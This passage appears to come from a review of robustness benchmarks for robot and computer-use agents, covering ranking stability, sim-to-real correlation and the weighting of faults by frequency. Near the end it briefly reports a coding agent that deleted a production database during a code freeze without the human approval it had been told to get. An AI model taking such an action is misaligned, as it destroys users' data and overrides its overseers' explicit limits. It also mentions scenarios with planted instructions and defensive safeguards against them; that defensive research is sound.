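| LIBERO-MOR, all faults | 7 | 2 of 21 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentHijack, pop-ups only | 9 | 4 of 36 | 0.78 | 2 | 5.2 |
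| AgentNoiseBench, user noise | 11 | 2 of 55 | 0.91 | 2 | 0 |
| AgentHijack, all corruptions | 9 | 0 of 36 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

In every test, most pairs of models keep their order. AgentHijack is the clearest case of scores falling while the ranking stays the same. Sun and colleagues include the clean score in their published average, but leaving it out doesn't change the ranking.

The last column gives the gap between the model that leads in clean conditions and the best model under perturbation. This gap doesn't follow tau closely. LIBERO-Plus has more reversals than the pop-up test, but choosing the clean leader loses less performance there because its three best models stay close in score.

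### Saturated tests and apparent reversals

Suppose that model A leads model B in clean conditions. Let S_A and S_B be their clean success rates, and r_A and r_B the shares of clean success that they retain. Under perturbation they succeed at rates S_A r_A and S_B r_B, so B overtakes A exactly when

r_B / r_A > S_A / S_B

A benchmark is saturated when many models score close to the maximum. The ratio of two models' clean scores is then almost 1, and a tiny difference in retention is enough to reverse their order. Among the five models with the best clean scores in LIBERO-RIG, this ratio is at most 1.01, so a model will overtake another if its retention is just over 1% higher.

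In AgentHijack, by contrast, UI-TARS-7B-DPO succeeds in 16.2% of clean tasks and the next model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, in 11.0%. To catch up under perturbation, Qwen would need to retain a share of its clean success 47% larger than the share UI-TARS retains. Because of this gap, the ranking stays the same even though retention ranges from 35% for the weakest model to 79% for UI-TARS.

Saturation also makes the clean ranking unreliable. If two models have true success rates of 97.5% and 97%, and each runs 500 separate episodes, the weaker one will come out ahead in more than a quarter of such tests. If it then falls behind the stronger model under perturbation, the perturbation will seem to have changed the ranking, when in fact the clean ranking was wrong.

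LIBERO-RIG has 2,000 clean episodes per model. The largest gap in clean scores among the top five models, between X-VLA and OpenVLA-OFT, is about 1 point. Even if all the episodes were independent, the 95% margin of error on that difference would also be about 1 point. Six of the ten pairs among these five models reversed, and about five would be expected to reverse if their clean order were pure chance.

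It is fairer to treat the five models as tied. Of the 18 remaining pairs, 17 keep their order and only X-VLA and π0 swap places, which gives a tau-b of 0.71. So LIBERO-RIG is weak evidence that a good clean score goes with poor robustness.

The same thing happens in LIBERO-MOR. Chen and colleagues write that perturbation reveals a different order from clean evaluation, citing CogACT overtaking AVA-VLA. In clean conditions, CogACT trailed AVA-VLA by only one point, or two episodes out of 200. Under perturbation, it leads AVA-VLA by almost 9 points, which is too much for chance, but it leads GR00T-N1.7 by only about 1 point, which could be chance even with 13,200 episodes per model. These results could both occur without perturbation changing a correct clean ranking. Part of the loss in LIBERO-MOR may come from the test setup, but that would affect the ranking only if it hit some models harder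 than others.

### Reversals that saturation can't explain

Under perturbation, some models overtake others that were well ahead of them. In LIBERO-Plus, π0-FAST, a version of π0 that represents movements differently, ranks eighth of ten on clean episodes, with 85.5% success, but fourth under perturbation, with 61.6%. The version of OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera starts about 10 points ahead of it, at 95.3%, but falls to 55.8%, about 6 points behind.

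In AgentNoiseBench, Qwen3-Max with reasoning leads GPT-5.2 by 87% to 81% in clean conditions but trails it by 56% to 61% under tool noise. Qwen3-Max also falls slightly behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o3, which started 14 and 17 points below it. Repeated runs of the same model typically differ by 2 to 4 points, and each score averages four runs, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the whole change. However, the published spread doesn't include variation from the choice of tasks, and Wang and colleagues used only a quarter of them.

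One model often accounts for much of the change in rankings. X-VLA is involved in five of the seven reversals in LIBERO-RIG, π0-FAST in four of the eight in LIBERO-Plus, and Qwen3-Max in three of the six under tool noise. Removing X-VLA raises tau from 0.50 to 0.81 in LIBERO-RIG, and removing π0-FAST raises it from 0.64 to 0.78 in LIBERO-Plus. A finding that rankings change substantially under perturbation may therefore reflect one unusual model.

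With so few models, tau is also imprecise. If the clean and perturbed orders of eight models were completely unrelated, seven or fewer reversals would still occur about 5% of the time. The tau of 0.50 in LIBERO-RIG is therefore barely enough to show that the two orders are related, and adding three or four models could change it a lot. The three LIBERO benchmarks also aren't independent evidence, since they use the same clean tasks and some of the same models.

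### How secure is the new leader?

A perturbed ranking can also be wrong. To test π0.5's lead at the middle severity, Cui and colleagues redrew the tasks 5,000 times, as they did for their margins of error, and ranked the models after each draw. They used the same draw for every model, and π0.5 came first in 99% of draws on LIBERO-Goal. Separate draws would have given some models easier tasks by luck and lowered that share to 83%.

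A sign-flip test also compared π0.5 with each rival, using the difference between the two models' success rates on each task. If the models were equally good, each difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. Ten tasks allow 1,024 combinations of signs, and the test counts how many produce an average difference at least as large as the observed one. A correction then accounts for the number of rivals.

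| Suite | Draws in which π0.5 ranks first | Rivals that the corrected test can't separate from π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 100% | None |
| LIBERO-Object | 100% | None |
| LIBERO-Goal | 99% | Cosmos Policy |
| LIBERO-10 | 65% | Cosmos Policy, OFT-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA, LingBot-VA |

Cui and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports π0.5's lead in three of the four suites. The redraws support the same conclusion, but the stricter test separates π0.5 from every rival in only two. On LIBERO-Goal, the corrected p-value against Cosmos Policy is 0.062, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. This borderline result doesn't show that the two models are equal. No model clearly leads on LIBERO-10.

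The top-ranked model also depends on perturbation severity. One level higher, Cosmos Policy ranks first on LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-10, although on LIBERO-10 it does so in only 53% of draws. At the highest level, π0.5 and OFT-Plus each have a roughly even chance of ranking first on LIBERO-Object.

### Each fault has its own order

Model rankings can change much more under a single fault than in an average over many faults. The table shows how the LIBERO-RIG models rank under each of four faults, averaged over the five severities.

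| Model | Clean | Scene camera moved | Commands rotated | Wrist camera moved | Command rate changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Cosmos Policy | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
| OFT-Plus | 3 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| π0.5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| π0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| MolmoAct | 7 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| NORA | 8 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| **Tau with the clean order** | | **0.57** | **0.86** | **0.00** | **−0.14** |

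π0.5 is the best model overall and the worst when the wrist camera moves. NORA, the weakest model overall, comes second there because it doesn't use a wrist camera. Cosmos Policy is second overall but last when the command rate changes. It predicts video together with its movements, and so does LingBot-VA, which does even worse under this fault on the one suite where it ran. Cui and colleagues suggest that training on video with a fixed frame rate ties a model's movements to that rate, but they have only these two models to go on.

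The overall ranking can therefore depend on which faults are tested. Three of LIBERO-RIG's eleven faults affect the scene camera's position, angle or lens. Without these three, X-VLA would average 81.6% and rank second instead of sixth, slightly ahead of Cosmos Policy at 80.7%. That ranking would be more useful for a robot whose scene camera is bolted to a wall. Similarly, half of π0-FAST's rise in LIBERO-Plus depends on camera changes. In an unweighted mean of the other six kinds of perturbation, it would rank sixth instead of fourth.

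In LIBERO-MOR, π0.5 leads overall, but under strong motion blur it retains 0.5% of its clean success rate, while TBD-VLA retains about 68%. When the instruction contains a distracting clause, OpenVLA-OFT and AVA-VLA almost always fail, so even UniVLA, the weakest model in clean conditions, outperforms both.

Pop-ups have a similar effect in AgentHijack. UI-TARS-1.5-7B falls from first place to third, behind UI-TARS-72B-DPO and UI-TARS-7B-DPO. It trails the 72B model by 5.2 points, slightly more than the 95% margin of error of about 4.8 points for two independent samples of 369 tasks. It trails the 7B model by 2.8 points, well within that margin. Another of the four reversals in rank is between GLM-4.5V and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose clean scores differ by 0.01 points.

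The most extreme example is in navigation. Among the agents that Jiang and colleagues tested, VLFM retains the largest share of its success under image faults but fails completely under Gaussian depth noise. WMNav, another object-search agent, largely withstands that noise. Of the three agents that follow instructions, ETPNav does well under image faults but retains the smallest share of its success when the wording changes, at 48%, compared with 58% for Uni-NaVid and 64% for NaVid.

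VLFM ranks first for retention, not for success rate. It succeeds in 50% of clean episodes and retains 94% of that under image faults, so its success rate falls to 47%. WMNav starts from 55% and would exceed 47% under the same faults if it retained more than about 86% of its clean success rate. It is therefore unclear which agent would be better for a robot with a dirty lens, even though VLFM is more robust.

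### When a reversal should change the choice

A reversal matters to a buyer only if the fault is common enough. Let a be the clean leader's lead in clean conditions and b its deficit to a rival under the fault. The rival has the higher success rate in use when the fault occurs in more than a share

w* = a / (a + b)

of episodes.

| Clean leader and rival | Clean lead | Deficit under the fault | Rival is better above |
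|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA and π0.5, hardware faults | 0.7 points | 13.6 points | 5% of episodes |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B and UI-TARS-72B-DPO, pop-ups | 1.8 points | 5.2 points | 26% of tasks |
| Qwen3-Max and GPT-5.2, tool noise | 6 points | 5 points | 55% of tasks |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera and π0-FAST, all faults in LIBERO-Plus | 9.8 points | 5.8 points | 63% of episodes |

These thresholds are affected by errors in the scores, and they assume that faults in use are as severe as the tested ones. They also suggest that the least statistically impressive reversals may be the most useful to a buyer. π0.5 scores almost as well as X-VLA in clean conditions and much better when the hardware is faulty. π0-FAST's rise from eighth place to fourth is more striking, but replacing the OpenVLA-OFT version with it would improve overall performance only if faults occurred in nearly two thirds of episodes.

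### What image classifiers led researchers to expect

Research on image classifiers had given good reason to expect stable rankings. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of labelled pictures, following the original procedures as closely as they could. In their paper, *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. But the order of the classifiers hardly changed, and a gain on the old test typically came with a larger gain on the new one. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of tuning to the same test images had not caused the drop.

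In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found the same pattern more widely. They compared classifiers' accuracy on familiar data with their accuracy on shifted data, including satellite images and photographs from wildlife cameras. For many of these shifts, when one accuracy was plotted against the other on rescaled axes, classifiers with very different designs fell close to a single line. If that held for agents, clean benchmark scores would overstate success, but the model with the highest score would still be the right choice.

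Miller and colleagues also found that the linear relationship was much weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, including Gaussian noise, and for a set of tissue images from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found cases in which the classifiers that were better on familiar data were worse on shifted data. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases because of the models they selected. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also reverse the relationship.

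The agent results fit the pattern only loosely. The classifiers that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from below 60% to above 80% accuracy on ImageNet, and such a wide spread helps keep the order stable. AgentHijack has a similarly wide spread relative to its scores, and its average order doesn't change. But the five leading models on LIBERO-RIG have such close clean scores that a linear fit would predict nearly the same perturbed score for all of them, and their actual perturbed scores are up to 14 points apart.

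Image classifiers usually all receive the same picture, but robots may differ in both their inputs and the kinds of command they send to their motors. For example, one robot may have a wrist camera or a depth sensor that another lacks. A fault in one of these parts harms only the agents that depend on it, which probably explains the sharpest changes in ranking, such as VLFM's collapse under depth noise and π0.5's last place when the wrist camera moves. Averaging over many faults evens out some of these differences, which is one reason why rankings based on averages change less than rankings under a single fault.

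Clean scores rank models fairly well when the models are far apart and the faults are varied. They are poor at identifying the best of several leading models, which is the choice buyers mostly face, and at predicting any model's rank under one particular fault.

### What a ranking should report

A table of ranks should give a margin of error for each score, and preferably the share of resamples in which each model takes each rank. The resampling should draw whole tasks instead of single episodes, because a model's rank may depend on two or three tasks that it happens to do well.

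Models that the test can't separate should count as tied, and a fixed gap in points is a poor criterion for ties. For example, in Cui and colleagues' comparison of faults at the middle severity, twisting the scene camera and changing the command rate differ by 19 points in average success, but the test doesn't separate them because the difference varies greatly between models and suites. The test does separate weak or strong movements from errors in the reported hand pose, which differ by only 2.3 points, because that difference is steady.

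Ties can also overlap. Model A may be indistinguishable from B, and B from C, while A is clearly better than C. Cui and colleagues show overlapping ties among the faults they study by giving each fault a set of letters, so that two faults share a letter exactly when the test can't distinguish them. The same method would work for models without forcing them into tiers that the data don't support.

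Finally, the overall ranking should appear alongside the ranking under each fault, so that readers can ignore faults they will never meet. Cui and colleagues also publish a table of the harshest level of each fault at which each model still succeeds in 80% of episodes. An asterisk marks every entry that would change if the success rate shifted by 2 points. An operator who knows that the camera mount may slip by 10 degrees can see from the table that π0.5, Cosmos Policy and OFT-Plus pass at that setting and the other five models tested on all four suites don't.

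## Whether perturbed scores carry over to real use

Most of the robot results so far come from simulators, because physical tests are slow. At one minute per attempt, LIBERO-RIG's 881,500 episodes would take a single physical arm about 20 months of continuous running. Anyone who uses simulated results to predict success in real use assumes that an artificial fault lowers performance about as much as a natural one, and that an agent that copes with the tested faults will cope with others.

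### NavTrust on a physical robot

Jiang and colleagues ran two of NavTrust's agents on a mobile robot in a robotics laboratory. Uni-NaVid uses only colour video, while ETPNav also uses depth. The table gives the number of steps (forward moves and turns) that each agent needed to reach the goal.

| Condition | Uni-NaVid | ETPNav | After a repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25 | 25 | |
| Dim light with sensor noise | failed | 50 | ETPNav 42 |
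| Black-outs | failed | 52 | ETPNav 46 |
| Words masked | 41 | failed | |
| Professional wording | 55 | failed | Uni-NaVid 33, ETPNav 49 |

The fix for the image faults was extra training on damaged images, and the fix for professional wording was a language model that rewrites the instruction before the agent receives it.

In all four perturbed conditions, the agent that held up better in simulation also did better on the physical robot. If each outcome were a coin toss, all four would match one time in 16. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because a single difference between the agents, such as ETPNav's depth camera, could explain both image results.

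Jiang and colleagues give one step count per condition and no success rates. If each count comes from a single run, we can learn very little from a failure, since even an agent that succeeds 95% of the time fails one run in twenty. In simulation, Uni-NaVid fails more than 40% of clean English episodes, so it could have failed either image test even without a fault in the images. The repaired agent took six fewer steps under black-outs, but that might be because it avoided a single wrong turn.

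The trial also doesn't establish whether real darkness has the same effect as simulated darkness. If Jiang and colleagues darkened the camera images in software, they did not test the physical robot in real darkness.

### Correlating simulated and physical scores

Larger studies run several models both in a simulator and on a physical robot, then measure how well the two sets of scores agree. The usual measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. It doesn't directly measure whether the simulator ranks the models correctly, so studies such as *SimFoundry* (2026) also report the mean maximum rank violation:

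MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j| v_ij

Here N is the number of models, R_i is model i's success rate on the physical robot, and v_ij is 1 if the simulator puts models i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three models succeed in 80%, 75% and 40% of physical attempts. A simulator that swaps the first two has an MMRV of 3 points. One that puts the worst model first and keeps the other two in order has an MMRV of 38 points, because a buyer who chose its top-ranked model would give up 40 points of success rate instead of 5.

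SIMPLER, introduced in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to make robot arms' simulated scores predict their scores on physical robots. It pastes the background from real camera images behind the simulated scene. This works only for a fixed camera, so SIMPLER can't test models that rely on a wrist camera, as most recent models do.

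Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *PolaRiS* that SIMPLER's scores correlate only weakly with the physical results of recent general-purpose models. Their own system turns a two-to-five-minute video scan of a real room into a simulated scene made of many small coloured discs, and a physics simulator handles movement and contact. After brief training on simulated data from other scenes, the models' simulated scores had an average Pearson correlation of 0.9 with their physical scores, and a correlation of 0.98 with RoboArena, a large benchmark on physical robots.

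These correlations are high, but they concern overall scores. A simulator could predict those well and still be wrong about how much a particular fault lowers them. Pearson correlation also does not measure whether the scores are at the right level. If every model succeeded exactly half as often in the simulator as on the physical robot, the correlation would be 1, but the success rates, which the overstatement formula uses, would all be wrong.

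*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) studies perturbations directly. It compares five VLA models on nine tabletop tasks, using 1,115 physical attempts and 11,800 simulated ones in SIMPLER and two newer simulators, VLA-Arena and REALM. The next table gives Spearman correlations. Like Kendall's tau, a Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

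| Simulator | Blur and lighting | Object layout | Wording | Unseen objects | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.20 | not tested | 0.40 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.575 |
| REALM | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

REALM has the highest mean correlation, but VLA-Arena perfectly predicted the ranking under reworded instructions. With only five models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time, so most of the individual correlations are weak evidence.

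The physical ranking is also uncertain. Each model made 45 attempts under each kind of perturbation, five at each of nine tasks, so each success rate has a 95% margin of error of up to about 15 points. REALM's MMRV averages only 3 points, so many of its apparent ranking errors could be errors in the physical ranking. Noise is less likely to explain VLA-Arena's MMRV of 19 points under blur and lighting changes.

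The study also compares how much damage each kind of perturbation does. For each model, it rescales the success rates so that the least damaging kind scores 0 and the most damaging scores 1.

| Where tested | Blur and lighting | Wording | Object layout | Unseen objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical robot | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
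| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.67 | not tested |

On the physical robot, unseen objects lowered all five models' scores the most. REALM ranks the four kinds of perturbation in the same order as the physical tests. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would work on object layout first and might neglect unseen objects. However, the rescaling removes the size of each loss, so a match in this table doesn't mean that a simulated perturbation lowers scores by as many points as a physical one.

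None of the four kinds moves the camera, although moving it seriously harmed performance in all three LIBERO benchmarks. The study didn't test LIBERO either. It is still unknown whether a physical arm would lose as much performance as LIBERO-RIG predicts when its camera mount slips.

Training the models in the simulator on ten demonstrations per task improved REALM's predictions. Its mean Spearman correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and its estimates of relative damage moved closer to the physical results. With 20 demonstrations, the damage estimates were worse than with no training. The study attributes this to overfitting, which made the models less sensitive to changes such as new wording. The 0.875 is probably somewhat optimistic, because ten demonstrations was the best of the settings compared against the same physical results.

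This finding may matter for LIBERO, since developers usually train models on LIBERO's own tasks before testing them there. If heavy training in one simulator changes which perturbations harm a model, LIBERO results may misrepresent that model's weaknesses on a physical robot.

### Robustness to faults outside the training

Research on image classifiers gives another reason for caution. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 classifiers under 213 conditions, including synthetic changes such as added noise and natural ones such as new photographs from a different source. Robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied collections of images was the main exception. It helped in several cases, but most of the drop in accuracy remained.

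LIBERO-RIG allows a similar comparison for robot arms, between OpenVLA-OFT and OFT-Plus, the version trained further on LIBERO-Plus's perturbations. Those perturbations include changes to the scene camera. The success rates below, from Cui and colleagues, are averaged over five severity levels.

| Fault | OpenVLA-OFT | OFT-Plus | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera in a new position | 59.0% | 78.7% | +19.7 points |
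| Scene camera twisted | 70.1% | 86.7% | +16.6 points |
| Different camera lens | 87.4% | 92.2% | +4.8 points |
| Robot base shifted | 58.9% | 60.8% | +1.9 points |
| Wrist camera twisted and shifted | 73.0% | 72.3% | −0.7 points |
| Commands rotated | 67.3% | 66.3% | −1.0 points |
| Table higher or lower | 80.3% | 78.5% | −1.8 points |
| **Mean of the eight faults outside the scene camera** | **77.5%** | **77.3%** | **−0.2 points** |

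The further training helped only with the scene camera, and not with the wrist camera, even though that fault also changes an image. LIBERO-Plus also varies the arm's starting pose, which resembles a shifted base, but OFT-Plus gained only 2 points there. OFT-Plus would look far more robust in a benchmark limited to the three scene-camera faults, where it would lead by 14 points, but the two models would tie in one limited to the other eight.

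OFT-Plus's gains on the scene camera show some generalisation beyond LIBERO-Plus's camera positions, because LIBERO-RIG uses its own code and severity settings to move the camera.

Such training can also lower clean performance. In a pilot, Cui and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed under randomly changed cameras. The model became very good at handling camera faults on two suites of short tasks, but its clean success rate on the long tasks of LIBERO-10 fell to 69%, from about 97% for the original model. A second version with more long tasks in its training data recovered to 85% but lost most of the gains on camera faults. Neither version beat the original overall or improved on faults that leave the image unchanged.

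### Four repairs for navigation agents

Jiang and colleagues compared four repairs. Three change ETPNav itself:

- **Data augmentation** trains the agent on damaged images and depth readings. The damage can change with every frame or stay the same for a whole episode.
- **Distillation** uses an agent with that training as a teacher. A second agent learns to match the teacher's decisions and internal features when its own inputs are damaged.
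- **Adapters** are small trainable additions to the networks that process images and depth, while the rest of each network stays fixed.

The next table gives the share of its clean success that ETPNav kept on part of R2R. With depth faults and no repair, that share was 0.62.

| Repair | Image faults | Depth faults |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, new damage in every frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Augmentation, same damage all episode | 0.92 | 0.72 |
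| Augmentation, more training on the worst faults | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Augmentation, stronger damage | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Adapters were the best repair for depth but by far the worst for images. With them, the agent succeeded in only 14% to 30% of image episodes, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to a mismatch between the adapters and the image network. Distillation is the best compromise. Keeping the damage constant within an episode worked better than changing it in every frame, perhaps because ETPNav builds its graph of places over many frames and constantly changing errors disrupt it.

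Average scores hide large differences between individual faults. Augmentation that kept the same damage throughout each episode led to 59% success under Gaussian depth noise but only 25% with missing readings. Augmentation that changed the damage in every frame led to 33% and 51%, respectively. An operator whose robot works among glass doors, which can cause missing readings, should therefore choose a different augmentation method from one whose depth camera is only noisy.

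All the retention figures match a clean success rate of 65%, the unrepaired agent's rate. Either no repair changed clean success, or Jiang and colleagues used the original rate throughout. If they used the original rate, the table would not show any loss of clean performance like the one in Cui and colleagues' pilot.

The fourth repair, which Jiang and colleagues call a safeguard, is the language model that rewrites instructions. It runs once per episode, removes unsafe text and paraphrases the rest in the style of the navigation dataset. A fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 raised retention under altered instructions by 0.14 for NaVid, 0.20 for Uni-NaVid and 0.32 for ETPNav. OpenAI's o3, which was prompted but not fine-tuned, raised it by 0.03, 0.08 and 0.20. It was better than Llama at paraphrasing unusual styles but worse at removing malicious text.

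In principle, a rewriter can handle wordings that nobody listed, because it converts them all into a style the agent knows, but it can't restore a landmark the user never mentioned.

### When the benchmark becomes the training set

Sun and colleagues built a more robust version of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best computer-use agent on their AgentHijack benchmark. They trained it by trial and error on 128 tasks sampled from the same benchmark. They also added a second model, the onlooker, which summarises each change on the screen so that the agent doesn't mistake a stray click for its own action. Before the task starts, the onlooker checks the screen against a list of known errors and requests a fresh start if it finds one.

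| Condition | Original agent | Repaired agent | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 24.2% | 27.8% | 3.6 points |
| Pop-ups | 10.3% | 21.5% | 11.2 points |
| Login demand | 10.5% | 20.2% | 9.7 points |
| Mean of the other seven corruptions | 20.3% | 22.8% | 2.4 points |

The repaired agent succeeds more often in every condition, but it did not become more robust to the seven corruptions other than pop-ups and login demands. Under those seven, it gained less than in clean conditions, and its retention fell from 84% to 82%.

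The gain on login demands may depend on the test setup. If the onlooker's request for a fresh start removes the login screen, the agent works in a clean environment, but an office worker's computer will still require the password after a restart.

AgentHijack applies nine corruptions to the same 369 tasks. If Sun and colleagues drew their 128 training tasks at random from the full set of corrupted tasks, about 30% of the 369 would appear in training under at least one corruption. If those tasks also stayed in the test, part of the gain could come from practice on them. The repaired agent kept its lead when Sun and colleagues varied the strength, content and position of the corruptions, but these were still kinds of corruption it had trained on.

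Any published list of perturbations can become a training target. The benchmark's code can produce unlimited damaged examples, so a developer can train an agent on the same faults that count towards the score. One of NavTrust's augmentation methods goes further by training most on the faults with the lowest scores in an earlier test.

Suppose a robot encounters ten equally common faults in use, and a benchmark tests five of them. Before training on these faults, the robot succeeds 60% of the time under each of the ten, so its benchmark score matches its average over all ten. Training on the five tested faults raises success under them to 90% and leaves the other five at 60%. The benchmark score rises to 90%, but the average over all ten rises only to 75%, so the score now overstates the robot's success rate under faults by 15 percentage points.

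Training a model on the listed perturbations makes sense when they match the faults that occur in use. A factory whose scene camera often slips should prefer OFT-Plus to OpenVLA-OFT, regardless of how either model performs on faults that don't occur there.

To find out how far an improvement extends, an evaluator can hold some perturbations back from the developers. New settings of a listed fault, such as a black disc in another part of the image, test whether the agent memorised details. A new kind of fault in the same sensor, such as a greasy smear, is a harder test, and a fault in another part of the robot is harder still. LIBERO-RIG happens to include the first and last of these tests, and OFT-Plus passes the first but fails the last. A held-out set stays useful only while developers can't tune their models to its results.

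Repairs to the software around a model may transfer better. Qi and colleagues studied how one small model, Qwen3-8B, failed in 24 simulated office scenarios, and added two safeguards. One labels everything a tool returns as untrusted data, and the other blocks risky actions, such as sending a message, until someone confirms them. They then applied the same safeguards to 13 other models on 100 scenarios, 76 of them new.

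All 13 models that Qi and colleagues tested improved with the safeguards. Weighted by severity, the share of failures ranged from 15% to 59% across models before the safeguards were added and from 0% to 44% afterward. But many of the scenarios contain planted instructions or improper requests instead of ordinary faults. The scenarios also share the same simulated tools, so Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards might not work as well elsewhere.

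### Putting frequencies into the formula

Even if simulated losses match physical ones, how far clean scores overstate reliability depends on how often faults occur. The next table applies the formula to invented shares of use and LIBERO-RIG's pooled success rates, which fall from 93.2% in clean conditions to 50.9% at severity 5.

| Workplace | Shares of use | Success in use | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
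| Well maintained | 90% clean, 8% severity 1, 2% severity 3 | 92.7% | 0.5 points |
| Poorly maintained | 40% clean, 40% severity 2, 20% severity 4 | 82.9% | 10.3 points |

In the well-maintained workplace, the clean score overstates reliability by less than its own uncertainty (95% interval 91.3% to 94.8%). The unweighted mean over the five severities, 72.5%, would underestimate reliability in both workplaces.

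The kind of fault matters as much as its severity. Suppose 60% of use is clean and the rest has a single fault at severity 3. If that fault is a scene camera in a new position, success in use is 74% and the clean score overstates it by 19 points. If the fault is an error in the reported hand pose, the clean score overstates success by less than 0.1 points.

Maintenance affects how much time a robot spends in each condition, because many hardware faults last until somebody fixes them. If a camera mount slips by 10 degrees once a month and staff notice after three days, the robot spends about 10% of its time with a twisted camera, which lowers its average success by 3.4 points. If staff notice within a day, the drop is about 1.1 points with the same model.

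The averages published for LIBERO-RIG and AgentNoiseBench don't weight each fault by how often it occurs in use, but operators could measure many of these frequencies themselves. If an inspector finds no instance of a fault in 300 randomly chosen episodes, the fault probably affects fewer than 1% of episodes. Even at severity 5, a fault that rare would lower average success by only about 0.4 points. The episodes need to come from different days and robots, though, because 300 episodes from one week may all share the same camera mount.

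### Sampling conditions as they occur in use

Qi and colleagues propose designing the whole test around frequencies and consequences. An evaluator divides the possible situations into regions by features such as the task, the tools, the length of the interaction and the severity of a failure. For each region, the evaluator estimates how often it arises in use and how costly a failure would be, from sources such as deployment logs, incident reports and expert judgement. The evaluator then chooses the set of scenarios Q that maximises

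α Cov(Q) + β Risk(Q) + η Comp(Q) − γ Red(Q)

The four terms measure how much of the space the set covers, how much it emphasizes serious failures, how often it combines several pressures, and how much of it is redundant. The coefficients α, β, η and γ set each term's importance. Qi and colleagues present this as a design principle rather than a fixed procedure, so two careful evaluators could choose different sets.

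Qi and colleagues cite a failure in which a coding agent deleted a production database with records of more than a thousand users. The agent did this during a code freeze and had been told to get human approval first.

Qi and colleagues' demonstration doesn't carry out the frequency part of their plan. It runs 100 scenarios in a synthetic environment and weights them from 1 to 5 by severity alone. They name using deployment logs as the next step. Until that is done, the demonstration can be used to compare risks between models, but not to forecast how often an agent will succeed at work.

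An evaluator doesn't have to test conditions in the same proportions as they occur, because the weights can come in afterwards. If n_c is the number of independent episodes under condition c, the variance of the estimated success rate in use is

Σ w_c² S_c (1 − S_c) / n_c

In the well-maintained workplace, a test of 1,000 episodes in natural proportions would include only 20 at severity 3. The 95% margin of error would be about 1.6 points for the success rate in use but 19 points for the success rate at severity 3. If the test instead had 600 clean episodes and 200 at each of the two severities, the margins would be 1.8 and 6 points. So testing rare faults more often makes the overall forecast only slightly less precise, provided that the evaluator weights the results by frequency.

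### A disturbance that reached a whole fleet

Sampling one episode at a time can still miss failures that arise when many agents meet the same fault at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across part of San Francisco, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. Waymo reported a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

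A test with one car at one dark traffic light would probably have shown little harm, because the staff would have answered quickly. The overstatement formula assigns each condition a fixed success rate, but here the chance of a smooth trip depended on how many other cars needed help at the same time. An evaluator would therefore have to treat a dark light with a slow reply as a separate condition, with its own success rate and share of use. The evaluator could not estimate that share from how often single lights fail, because the long waits came from many lights failing together.
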